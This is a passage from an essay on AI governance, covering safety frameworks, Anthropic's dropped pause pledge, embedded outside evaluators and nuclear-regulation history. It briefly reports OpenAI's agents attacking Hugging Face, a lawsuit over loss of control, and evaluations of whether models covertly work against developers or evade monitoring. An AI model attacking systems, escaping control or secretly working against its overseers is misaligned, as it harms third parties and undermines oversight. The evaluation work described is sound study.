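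The race also sped up the public project. That was welcome in genetics, where speed did little harm, but an AI overseer might not want the same effect. Amodei admits that a careful AI company near the front also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's example encourages rivals to copy its pursuit of superintelligence along with its safety practices.

### How safety frameworks spread

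A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules about which safeguards each dangerous capability requires. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that can help make biological weapons until it can reliably block requests for that help. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and describes it as the first policy of its kind.

OpenAI followed with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. A few days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised governments to publish frameworks. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the limits they had set. In 2025 California passed a law, SB 53, that requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes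 effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties.

We would expect this sequence if rivals had copied Anthropic and lawmakers had then copied the companies. However, Anthropic's idea drew on the work of the outside researchers who later became METR. Before the first international AI safety summit, in November 2023, the British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies, including how they would tighten safeguards as models improved. OpenAI's framework appeared about six weeks after that summit, so it could have been a response to Anthropic, to the government or to both.

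The companies that took longest to publish safety policies are more informative. While OpenAI's framework was still a trial version, a critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* noted that xAI, Meta and DeepSeek had no public safety policies. Meta published a framework and xAI published a draft in February 2025, just as the deadline they had accepted in Seoul arrived. Anthropic's policy had been public for well over a year by then, so the government deadline seems to have prompted them to publish, rather than a competitor's example.

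Anthropic still made some difference, in my judgement of the dates at least as a supplier of a working model.

 Officials could ask for something that one company had already agreed to, which is easier than asking for something untried.

The practice of publishing frameworks spread better than their content did. The same critic thought OpenAI's early security requirements were inadequate and complained that Google DeepMind had listed levels of security without committing to use them. SB 53 lets each developer choose its own danger thresholds and safeguards. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic wrote a separate document to comply with SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. He takes this as a sign that a company can comply with the law through one document while keeping its real policy in another.

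In a June 2026 essay, Amodei suggested another way a leading developer affects policy. He argued that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld because of its hacking abilities, proved that AI had become a matter of national strategic importance. On this account, the model's capabilities changed the debate more than any example of good conduct did. A governance body could cause the same kind of alarm by testing a company's model and publishing the results.

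### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

The most demanding promise in Anthropic's original policy was to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a new level of capability and the required safeguards weren't ready, and to resume only once they were. Anthropic removed that promise in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic now argues some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because a careful company that stops alone may fall behind less careful ones. Anthropic therefore turned some of its requirements into recommendations for the whole industry, including a demanding standard for protecting models from theft. GovAI stresses that Anthropic did not lower any safeguards already in place.

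Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. It will seldom have such a lead, because the median stay at the top of Epoch's index is about seven weeks. The policy also makes Anthropic most likely to pause when it has the least to lose by pausing.

Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who wrote that the company would no longer be "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

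This reversal is the best available evidence against the idea that a developer can spread restraint by example when that restraint puts companies at a disadvantage. Anthropic's promise had been on paper for 29 months. Anthropic was a leading company throughout and had strong reasons to want others to join it, and the companies at Seoul had agreed to something similar. Yet Anthropic evidently didn't believe that its rivals would stop when it did. Companies can also follow one another towards weaker commitments. OpenAI had already written in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

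Anthropic's defenders can reasonably say that admitting a promise is unworkable is better than quietly breaking it in an emergency. But Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that after the change many close observers believed the company had broken its word, and some no longer trusted any safety commitments from AI laboratories. By July Anthropic had revised the policy four more times, according to the changelog of version 3.4. Many of those revisions may have been sensible, but rivals can't plan around a policy that Anthropic is free to rewrite.

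### The September pledges

In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuous, "employee-like" access. They would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. They would have desks, badges, company computers, direct contact with staff and the right to publish without Anthropic's editorial control, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) ("Anthropic's CEO wrote the same as the researcher who resigned"). Anthropic could remove sensitive information but not findings it disliked.

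Infobae also notes that letting outsiders watch was the only step Anthropic would take alone, and that its proposals for slowing down depended on other companies and governments.

Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would admit evaluators on similar terms. Anthropic's announcement probably determined when he made the promise and how he worded it, but OpenAI was under other pressures too and might well have accepted some form of outside assessment anyway. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Altman said that his company had already been discussing the pace of development for weeks. In January, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) had argued in *Frontier AI Auditing* for rigorous third-party assessment of leading AI companies.

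Both companies have since let evaluators in. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes those agreements in detail.

| Company | Evaluator | Announced work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risk assessments, with employee-like access and published results |
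| Anthropic | Accenture | Embedded evaluation, which Anthropic pays for |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer; six people for four months |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the quality of its monitoring |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour after training |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Analysis of models' inner workings during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

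Under OpenAI's version, the four outside organisations can see much less than an employee can. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff can speak freely only to people OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve the company before discussing anything substantive.

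Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI told its critics that no standards exist yet for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

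In October, OpenAI had dismissed three employees, two of whom believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report reproduced in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputed their account and said they had violated its rules on sensitive information. One of the dismissed employees said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

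Anthropic has made more of its promised access available, but Mowshowitz thinks neither company has delivered all of it. He attributes this to companies having intellectual property to protect and to full access for outsiders being expensive and annoying to provide. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports another difficulty, which is that Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

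Two months after Altman's pledge, OpenAI had brought respected evaluators into the company, the part of the pledge that outsiders could easily see. It had held back much of the harder part, such as unsupervised conversations and internal messages. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned in September that the pledges might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little effect on decisions.

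Government influence also seems to have grown after September. On the 29th, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that included independent evaluation. OpenAI's announcement of its four agreements said they supported its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz points out that the announcement did not mention Altman's promise to match Anthropic. California sued OpenAI that week over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control over its systems.

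### Slowing down alone

Anthropic's recent training delay doesn't fit the pattern of promises that require little sacrifice. On 30 November, Amodei revealed that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he said no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Six weeks is nearly as long as the median stay at the top of Epoch's index, so the delay could be a considerable sacrifice.

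The delay shows that a leading developer will sometimes make a real sacrifice without being forced to. But Anthropic chose the timing and length itself, and announced the delay after deciding on it. A company can do this when the sacrifice looks bearable without promising to do it when the sacrifice is large. Anthropic also kept selling new models. Actualno.com's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) ("Fear of losing control") notes that it had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier that month. Nobody yet knows whether the delay will lead rivals to do the same.

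OpenAI had paused some of its work in September after problems with its agents. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's essay, the company said the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage and asked for shared safety standards. Each company had accepted some delay unilaterally, and both wanted rules that would make their competitors accept it too.

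The evidence therefore supports a limited version of the influence premise. Practices that were easy to adopt and easy to see, such as publishing a framework or admitting evaluators on agreed terms, spread within months or a couple of years. Anthropic's standing promise to pause was more demanding and did not last. But there are only a few cases, and governments were asking for the easier practices at the same time, so nobody can say how far those practices would have spread by example alone.

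Amodei seems to accept that setting an example has limits. Mowshowitz quotes his view that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that he suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days for a law covering every company. That is at least four times as long as the wait Anthropic has been willing to adopt alone.

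## Conflict of interest when one body develops and regulates

A company that decides how long to wait before using its own model has a stake in the decision. A governance body with its own laboratory would too, even without shareholders, and its decisions would bind everyone else. The integrity premise is that this stake will not bias the body's judgement.

### What a stake does to a decision

In a hypothetical example, an agency has to decide whether to delay a new AI model for more safety work. The delay would cost society $1 billion in lost benefits and prevent a possible accident that would do $100 billion of harm. An impartial regulator would compare the cost of the delay with the harm multiplied by its probability. It would therefore delay the model if the probability of the accident were above 1 per cent, because 1 per cent of $100 billion is $1 billion.

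Now suppose the agency built the model itself, and a delay would also cost its own programme $1.5 billion, because the treasury would give that money to another department. This transfer is a loss to the agency but not to society as a whole. The agency therefore counts the cost of delay as $2.5 billion and delays only when the risk is above 2.5 per cent. At a risk of 2 per cent, it would release the model, accepting an expected harm of $2 billion to save society $1 billion.

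A separate regulator can make the opposite mistake and be too cautious. If the public blames it for accidents but never for benefits that arrive late, it may count only $0.3 billion of the cost of waiting, and so delay whenever the risk of an accident is above 0.3 per cent.

| Who decides | Cost of delay it counts | Delays when the risk is above |
|---|---|---|
| An impartial regulator | $1 billion | 1 per cent |
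| A regulator that built the model | $2.5 billion | 2.5 per cent |
| A separate regulator that overlooks most benefits | $0.3 billion | 0.3 per cent |

An agency can favour a low estimate of its own model's risk without anyone lying. Such risks are hard to estimate, and if honest estimates range from 1 to 4 per cent, an engineer who has spent two years on the model may sincerely prefer 2.

Defenders of a combined body can reply that a developer also has a lot to lose from an accident. If a disaster would cost the agency itself $50 billion, it would count the harm as $150 billion, and its threshold would fall from 2.5 to about 1.7 per cent. The threshold would return to 1 per cent only if the agency expected a disaster to cost it $150 billion. Its managers would also have to care about that loss as much as about the delay, although the delay would hurt them this year and the accident might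 happen under their successors.

Which mistake does more damage depends on how common each level of risk is. If risks were spread evenly between 0 and 2.5 per cent, the agency that built the model would do about four and a half times as much damage through its errors as the overcautious regulator. But small risks are usually more common than large ones. If each level of risk below 1 per cent were five times as common as each level above it, the overcautious regulator would do slightly more damage. Arithmetic can't settle the matter, so the record of real agencies is important.

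### The Atomic Energy Commission's two jobs

The US Atomic Energy Commission is the closest historical case. Its first chairman, David Lilienthal, had led the consultants behind the 1946 plan for an international authority. The government had a monopoly on nuclear technology until 1954, when Congress opened it to private companies. Congress told the commission to encourage these companies to build nuclear power plants, protect the public from those plants, and continue making nuclear weapons. Walker (2000), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946*, calls these functions "in many respects inseparable and incompatible", though the 1946 consultants had considered their inseparability a strength.

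Walker was the official historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which exists because Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, so his employer had some reason to welcome a harsh verdict on the older agency. He writes in the preface to *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992) that the NRC gave him full access to documents and placed no restrictions on him. He also often defends the Atomic Energy Commission's engineers against their critics.

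The commission was a very large developer, though mostly through contractors. In 1952 it employed about 6,700 people, and its contractors employed about 135,000. It owned the weapons plants, the national laboratories and several experimental reactors. Private utilities owned the commercial power plants, but the commission had a stake in those too. It offered to do research for the utilities in its laboratories, subsidise more research by industry and waive charges for nuclear fuel for seven years.

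Its commissioners were under pressure to show results. In 1953 one of them, Thomas Murray, warned of a "nuclear power race" with the Soviet Union, and many officials feared that the United States would lose prestige if it fell behind. The congressional committee that supervised the commission was also impatient, and in 1956 two of its members proposed a law that would have required the commission to build six pilot plants itself. Congress narrowly rejected the bill, but the threat of such a law remained.

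The commission's staff wrote careful rules on radiation, and its leaders knew that one accident could destroy the young industry. But they also worried that strict rules would frighten companies away. As Walker puts it, officials found it easier to assume that somebody would solve the safety problems than that anyone would build the reactors. They considered growth more urgent than regulation, though not more important.

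### A reactor near Detroit

In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied for a permit to build a fast breeder reactor on Lake Erie, within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. A fast breeder makes more nuclear fuel than it uses. The design was much less familiar than the water-cooled reactors other companies wanted to build. The application was the first under the Atomic Energy Commission's own programme for demonstrating nuclear power.

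A panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reviewed such plans for the commission. The panel reported that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run at that site without danger to the public. It doubted that the company could answer its questions in time and urged the commission to do more experiments with fast breeders first.

The commission did not release the report. In June its chairman, Lewis Strauss, defended his budget before a congressman who doubted that the company would ever build anything. Strauss replied that the company would break ground on 8 August and that he planned to attend. The commission had not yet decided whether to grant the permit. The next day Murray, who wanted more money for research, revealed the panel's doubts. When the governor of Michigan asked for the report, the commission refused.

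The commission's own staff were more optimistic than the outside panel because the company had agreed to run tests. On 2 August the commissioners approved the permit by three votes to one, with Murray against. They added the word "conditional" to make clear that the company had to settle the safety questions before operating the reactor. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted, "We are doing something that we ordinarily would not do." He explained that waiting for the usual assurance might delay a very important programme.

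Vance's reason closely matches the invented example. The programme belonged to the commission, and he counted its delay as a drawback of caution. A construction permit exposed nobody to radiation, since the company needed a second licence before it could load fuel. The commission could refuse that licence, but a refusal becomes much harder once a company has spent a fortune on a finished plant. An AI agency would face a similar difficulty if it trained an expensive model and left the safety questions until just before release.

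Members of the congressional committee were furious and had their staff study whether separate agencies should promote and regulate nuclear power. The staff advised against separating the two roles, mainly because they thought it would be hard to recruit qualified people for purely regulatory work. This is the talent premise, used here as a reason to leave a known conflict of interest in place.

Congress made smaller changes in 1957. It established the expert panel in law, made the panel's reports on licences public and required a public hearing on every reactor application. The commission opposed all three measures but accepted them because they were part of a bill it strongly wanted. Private insurers would cover a reactor for no more than $60 million, and the bill added $500 million of government cover.

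The reactor, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, started its first chain reaction in August 1963. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fermi* gives the later history. In October 1966, while operators were raising the power, a loose metal plate blocked the flow of liquid sodium that cooled part of the fuel. Two fuel assemblies began to melt. Alarms sounded, the operators shut the reactor down and no abnormal amount of radiation escaped. Repairs took three years and nine months. The company restarted the reactor but decided in 1972 to close it permanently. According to *Time*, the plant had cost $85 million.

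According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, written by critics of the industry, the accident repeated almost every key feature of one at an experimental sodium-cooled reactor in California seven years earlier. The California reactor was part of the commission's own research programme, so the commission had both a warning and the relevant experience, yet the same kind of accident happened again. This doesn't prove that the panel was right in 1956, because the panel had said only that nobody knew enough, and the lack of casualties doesn't prove that the commissioners were right to approve the permit.

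### The emergency cooling dispute

Utilities began ordering nuclear plants in large numbers in the mid-1960s, and each new design was much bigger than the last. By the end of the decade manufacturers were selling 1,000-megawatt reactors, although nobody had much experience running one larger than 200 megawatts. Between 1965 and 1970 the commission's licensing and inspection work grew by about 600 per cent, while its regulatory staff grew by about 50 per cent.

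Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, so if a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, the fuel can melt. Engineers had relied on the thick containment building around the reactor to hold in the radioactive material. But in 1967 a task force that the commission had set up at its expert panel's urging reported that a melting core in a large reactor might break through it. As reactors grew larger, safety therefore came to depend heavily on the emergency cooling system, which was supposed to flood the core with water before it melted.

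The US Atomic Energy Commission planned a test reactor in Idaho to find out what happens when a reactor loses its coolant. Poor management, a change of design and a shortage of money repeatedly delayed it. The shortage arose partly because the commission moved funds from this and other safety research on existing reactors to the development of fast breeder reactors, despite complaints from its expert panel and regulatory staff. Its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, called breeder development a national priority.

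In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran preliminary tests on a nine-inch, electrically heated model of a reactor core. They let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. High steam pressure blocked the emergency water's path, and about 90 per cent of it flowed out through the break without reaching the core. The tests showed that the commission's methods of predicting an accident were unreliable, but not that emergency cooling would fail in a real reactor, which differed from the model in many ways.

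The results came when utilities wanted faster licences, opponents were challenging several new plants and Seaborg was asking President Nixon to support the breeder. The commission tried to keep the tests from the public and withheld information about them from the congressional committee. In June 1971, before its task force had finished studying the problem, it published interim rules for emergency cooling, which forced some plants to run at lower power.

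When news of the tests got out, critics demanded a halt to licensing and the closure of the 11 plants then operating. Some scientists in the commission's own laboratories shared their doubts about the rules. The commission held 135 days of hearings over a year and a half, which filled more than 22,000 pages of transcript. According to a later edition of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's official history, the hearings exposed divisions among the commission's own experts and further damaged its credibility.

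Walker calls the final rules' changes to the interim ones "small but important", so the commission's quick technical judgement was close to the one it reached after long public argument. The conflict of interest seems to have harmed the commission's choice of research and its honesty about bad news more than it harmed the rules. That is still serious, because an overseer needs people to believe it when it says something is safe.

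The dispute gives some support to the knowledge premise. The commission learned about the cooling problem through experiments in its own laboratories, and an agency that only read companies' applications might have missed it. But the commission could have done this safety research without promoting breeders, and the breeder programme took money away from the research.

Other evidence suggests that the commission cared about more than promoting nuclear power. In June 1971 it proposed cutting permitted releases of radioactive material from power plants about a hundredfold, despite protests from industry and from many radiation experts who thought the old limits were safe. It also imposed design standards that manufacturers disliked.

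### The split of 1974

Seaborg resigned in July 1971. His successor, James Schlesinger, told an industry meeting that October that the commission would no longer fight the industry's battles and would act as "a referee serving the public interest". He angered utilities by accepting a court ruling that the commission had not taken its environmental duties seriously enough. But he was still in charge of both developing breeder reactors and weapons and regulating power plants. Critics compared this to letting a fox guard a henhouse. Schlesinger's change of tone did not restore public confidence.

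Congress finally acted after the Arab oil embargo of 1973. Nixon wanted a new agency that could concentrate on licensing nuclear plants and, presumably, do it faster. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) describes how the act divided the Atomic Energy Commission's work between the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Energy Research and Development Administration, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

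The law gave the new regulator five commissioners from both parties. It also set up a research office within the regulator with a substantial budget, so the regulator did not depend on the developers for all its knowledge after the two were separated. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission says on its history blog that both the industry and its opponents welcomed the change, the industry because it hoped for quicker licences and the opponents because they hoped for stricter ones.

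Before 1974, the commissioners could overrule the regulatory staff's recommendations for the sake of development. The main gain afterwards was that the regulator's own decision was final. Its legal duty was also plainly to ensure safety.

Separating regulation from development did not immediately make the new commission effective. In March 1979, a stuck valve and a series of operator errors melted about half of a reactor's core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Similar malfunctions had happened at other plants, but nobody had collected the reports and passed on the warning. The commission had no reactor programme to protect, so a conflict of interest can't explain the failure. It had focused on broken pipes and paid too little attention to small faults and human error. After the accident, it set up an office to study reports from working plants and expanded its programme of resident inspectors,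 with at least two at each site.

### Other dual mandates

Congress and the executive branch have since changed the mandates of two other US agencies after disasters. From 1958, the Federal Aviation Administration had to promote civil aviation as well as keep it safe. According to Flying's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA’s Original ‘Dual Mandate’?*, the agency was criticized for having both roles after ValuJet Flight 592 crashed in Florida in May 1996, killing all 110 people on board. That October, Congress removed promoting the airline industry from its mandate.

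The 1996 change was limited. The U.S. Code (2011) makes safety the highest priority but still lists "encouraging and developing civil aeronautics" among the things the agency's head must consider. The agency also continued to run the country's air traffic control system while overseeing its safety. Flying had been getting safer for decades before 1996 and continued to do so afterward, so it is hard to tell whether the new wording had any effect.

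The US Minerals Management Service leased areas of the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them for the government and enforced the safety rules on their rigs. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and causing an enormous oil spill. The following month the Secretary of the Interior ordered the service split into three bodies, for leasing, safety and revenue. The presidential commission on the disaster concluded that the agency's interest in revenue had competed with safety from the start. It also found that inspectors lacked training and resources, which a reorganisation alone would not fix.

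These bodies had quite different stakes, and only one of them was developing the technology it regulated.

| Body | What it promoted | Its own stake | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Commission | Private nuclear power | Laboratories, experimental reactors and the breeder programme | Congress split it in 1974 |
| Federal Aviation Administration | Civil aviation | Air traffic control, but no aircraft industry of its own | Congress removed most promotional duties in 1996 |
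| Minerals Management Service | Offshore oil and gas leasing | Revenue for the government | The Interior Secretary ordered a split in 2010 |
| International Atomic Energy Agency | Peaceful nuclear energy | Technical aid programmes, but no reactors | It keeps both duties |

In all three American cases, reform came after a scandal or disaster had made the dual mandate embarrassing. The reforms show how politicians explain failures, but they are weaker evidence that dual mandates cause them, because agencies with a single duty fail too, as Three Mile Island showed. The Atomic Energy Commission is stronger evidence because its internal records show officials citing the needs of their programme when they made safety decisions.

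The International Atomic Energy Agency looks like a counterexample. Since 1957 it has both promoted nuclear energy and inspected nuclear facilities, and it has often made findings against its own members. In 2005, for example, its board found that Iran had failed to comply with its safeguards agreement.

The agency's two duties conflict less than the Atomic Energy Commission's did. Its inspectors mainly look for material that a government might have diverted to weapons. Finding some is bad for that government but need not slow the construction of power stations elsewhere. Missing a diversion would damage the agency's promotional work more than finding one would, because countries would become more reluctant to sell one another nuclear equipment.

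A sharper conflict could arise over reactor safety, where strict rules raise costs. But national regulators license reactors and can close them, while the international agency mostly sets standards that governments can choose whether to follow. Its record is therefore good evidence that a dual mandate doesn't always corrupt an overseer. An AI body that helped poorer countries use AI and also checked for military misuse might work similarly. The record is much weaker evidence that a body could train a frontier model and then judge impartially whether that model is safe enough to release.

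### When a separate regulator faces a public developer

Splitting the two jobs leaves another problem if the developer is still part of the government, because the regulator then has to discipline another public body, perhaps one with allies in the legislature. In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro tested whether this matters by comparing public and private organisations that do the same work under the same rules.

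The air pollution data cover 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Government bodies owned 11 per cent of the plants and 18 per cent of the hospitals. The drinking water data cover 4,277 utilities from 2010 to 2013, each serving at least 10,000 people. Government bodies owned about 89 per cent of these. The Environmental Protection Agency sets the standards in both fields, and state governments do much of the enforcement.

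Public facilities may differ from private ones in ways unrelated to ownership. A public hospital may serve a poorer area, for example. The researchers therefore used statistical models to control for local income, poverty and unemployment, the facility's earlier violations, and differences between states and years. They also controlled for the size of the air polluters and the size and water source of the utilities.

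| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones |
|---|---|
| Breaking air pollution rules | 9 per cent more likely |
| Serious or persistent air violations | 20 per cent more likely |
| Health violations by water utilities | 14 per cent more |
| Failures to test water or report results | 29 per cent more |
| Any sanction after an air violation | 1 per cent less likely |
| A fine after an air violation | 20 per cent less likely |
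| Formal enforcement after a water violation | 3 per cent less likely |

These differences are relative, and some are small in absolute terms. Only about 5 per cent of the power plants and hospitals were serious violators in an average year, so a 20 per cent increase adds about one facility in a hundred.

The results on violations are stronger than those on penalties. All four differences in violations are statistically significant, but the lower rate of fines is the only significant difference in penalties. Konisky and Teodoro argue that the other differences are not sampling errors, because their data include nearly every regulated facility. That is true as a description of those years, but chance could still explain why regulators took formal action slightly less often against public utilities.

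When the study included every kind of large polluter instead of just power plants and hospitals, public facilities still broke the air rules slightly more often, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. The researchers think this is because the wider group mixes very different businesses. The data also don't show why a regulator decided against a fine, so the pattern fits the researchers' explanation but may fit others too.

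They give two reasons. First, public managers often find it harder to comply because they need politicians or voters to approve the money for new equipment, whereas a company can usually pass the cost on to customers. Second, penalties are less effective against public bodies. A fine on a public body falls on the same taxpayers the regulator is supposed to protect, and a threat to close it is hardly believable. The researchers point out that the Environmental Protection Agency couldn't put the US Navy out of business for polluting.

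A public body can also appeal to its political allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority spent years fighting environmental laws that held up its Tellico Dam. After it lost in court and in front of other agencies, Congress exempted the dam.

*Environmental Regulation*, a policy brief by Teodoro and Konisky (2015), suggests subsidies to help public bodies comply, stronger political leadership, different incentives for regulators, and privatisation. Konisky has warned against treating the results as a simple case for privatisation, which can bring problems such as a loss of accountability (Indiana University, *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations*).

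Most of the public bodies in the study were local, and none was developing a new technology. A national AI laboratory would probably be harder to discipline than a town's water utility. It might cost hundreds of billions of dollars, work on military projects and have the backing of the head of government. Its regulator would know that delaying the next model could look like helping China. An AI regulator could at least impose the same deadlines, tests and publication rules on public and private developers, which would make special treatment easier to notice.

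### Whether separation made the nuclear regulator too cautious

Many supporters of nuclear power think the 1974 split fixed one problem but created a worse one. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has no duty to get power plants built. Its commissioners will have to answer to Congress if a reactor melts down, but not if a company gives up on a plant after years of reviews. Delay can also harm people's health, because utilities that don't build nuclear plants may burn more coal and pollute the air. A regulator that ignores this harm is like the one in the invented example that counts only $0.3 billion of a $1 billion cost.

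Congress accepted part of this argument. The ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in July 2024, required the commission to rewrite its mission statement so that its work would not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy or its benefits to society. The act also reduced fees for companies applying to build advanced reactors.

President Trump went much further in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300. In it, he complained that only two of the reactors the commission had authorised for construction since 1978 had entered commercial operation. He told the commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, rewrite its regulations and reconsider its assumption that even very small doses of radiation are harmful.

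The count of two reactors exaggerates the commission's part in the decline. Utilities stopped ordering new plants in 1978, before the Three Mile Island accident and three years after the commission opened, and the commission couldn't approve plants that nobody applied to build. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's official history records that the commission granted full-power licences to more than 40 reactors in the nine years after August 1980, most of which already had construction permits from the mid-1970s. High construction costs and falling public support after the accident also discouraged new orders, though stricter rules added to those costs.

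Nuclear licensing was already slow before the United States split regulation from promotion. The Atomic Energy Commission enthusiastically promoted nuclear power while regulating it, yet its average time to process a construction permit rose from about a year in 1965 to more than 18 months in 1970. One utility executive called the process "a modern day Spanish Inquisition". Permits took longer because the agency had too few qualified staff and the new reactors raised hard questions. An agency that both develops and regulates a technology can therefore be slow as well as compromised by its conflict of interest.

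The 2024 law suggests that a legislature could make a separate regulator less cautious, without giving it a programme to protect, by requiring it to consider a technology's benefits and give reasons for each delay. In the invented example, this would raise the cost the regulator counts from $0.3 billion towards $1 billion, without adding the $1.5 billion that would bias it in the other direction.

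A fixed deadline is a cruder tool, because it helps when officials are slow for no good reason but can't supply missing knowledge. In 1956 the expert panel objected that nobody knew enough about fast breeders. An official facing a deadline would have had to either refuse the permit or grant it without knowing enough, and a government that wanted more reactors would have made refusal uncomfortable.

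Speed would matter more for AI than it does for reactors. The leader on Epoch's index of AI capabilities changes so often that an 18-month review would span about eleven leaders. A regulator that slow would either block frontier development or become irrelevant to it. This is a good reason to give the regulator more staff and earlier access to models, which it can have without developing models itself.

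Some of the 2025 reforms revived the old conflict of interest. One executive order told the Department of Energy, which inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's work of developing reactors, to approve test reactors outside its national laboratories, with the aim of having three running by 4 July 2026. Another, Executive Order 14300, told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to create a faster route for designs that the Energy or Defense Department had already tested. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the NRC's commissioners, who said the president had given no cause. A regulator that is legally separate from developers may still hesitate to delay a reactor when the president has set a date for it to start.

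## Capture and the concentration of power

An overseer with no programme of its own can still come to serve somebody other than the public. An industry may gradually win it over, or a head of government may pressure it, as President Trump did when he set a date for new test reactors. The resulting damage depends partly on what the overseer controls, and a body that has built a frontier model controls the model as well as the rules.

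### How an industry acquires its regulator

The economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. The article became the standard source for the idea of "regulatory capture", although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase in it.

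Stigler started from the state's power to coerce, which no private citizen has. He thought an industry could use that power to obtain subsidies, keep out new competitors, hamper substitute products or fix prices. A subsidy attracts new firms that want a share of it, so an established industry often prefers that the state keep them out. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which airlines could fly between American states, had not approved any new major carrier since its creation in 1938.

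Voters put up with this because each of them loses very little. Stigler estimated that the quotas on imported oil cost at least $5 billion a year, or roughly $25 for each American. Hardly anyone would study oil policy to save $25, but the refiners had a strong reason to. ProMarket (2021) explains that a small group of producers can organise more easily than millions of consumers, and can then pay for lobbying, election campaigns and jobs for politicians who leave office.

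Stigler's best evidence concerned lorries, which were taking freight from the railways in the early 1930s. Texas and Louisiana allowed a lorry to carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Comparing the states, Stigler found looser weight limits where farmers owned many lorries, where rail journeys were too long for lorries to be much of a threat, and where the roads were good. These factors explained about half the variation in the limits on four-wheel lorries. The first two fit his theory well, but the third would also be expected if officials simply wanted to protect the roads.

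An AI company could seek the same favour by lobbying for a licence that only the present leaders could afford. But *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have seldom lobbied for such barriers. It expects many other groups whose incomes AI threatens, including lawyers, universities, hospitals and media companies, to pressure an AI regulator. If these groups captured the regulator, they could make its rules too strict, for example by stopping a model that gives good legal advice from giving it.

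### What counts as proof

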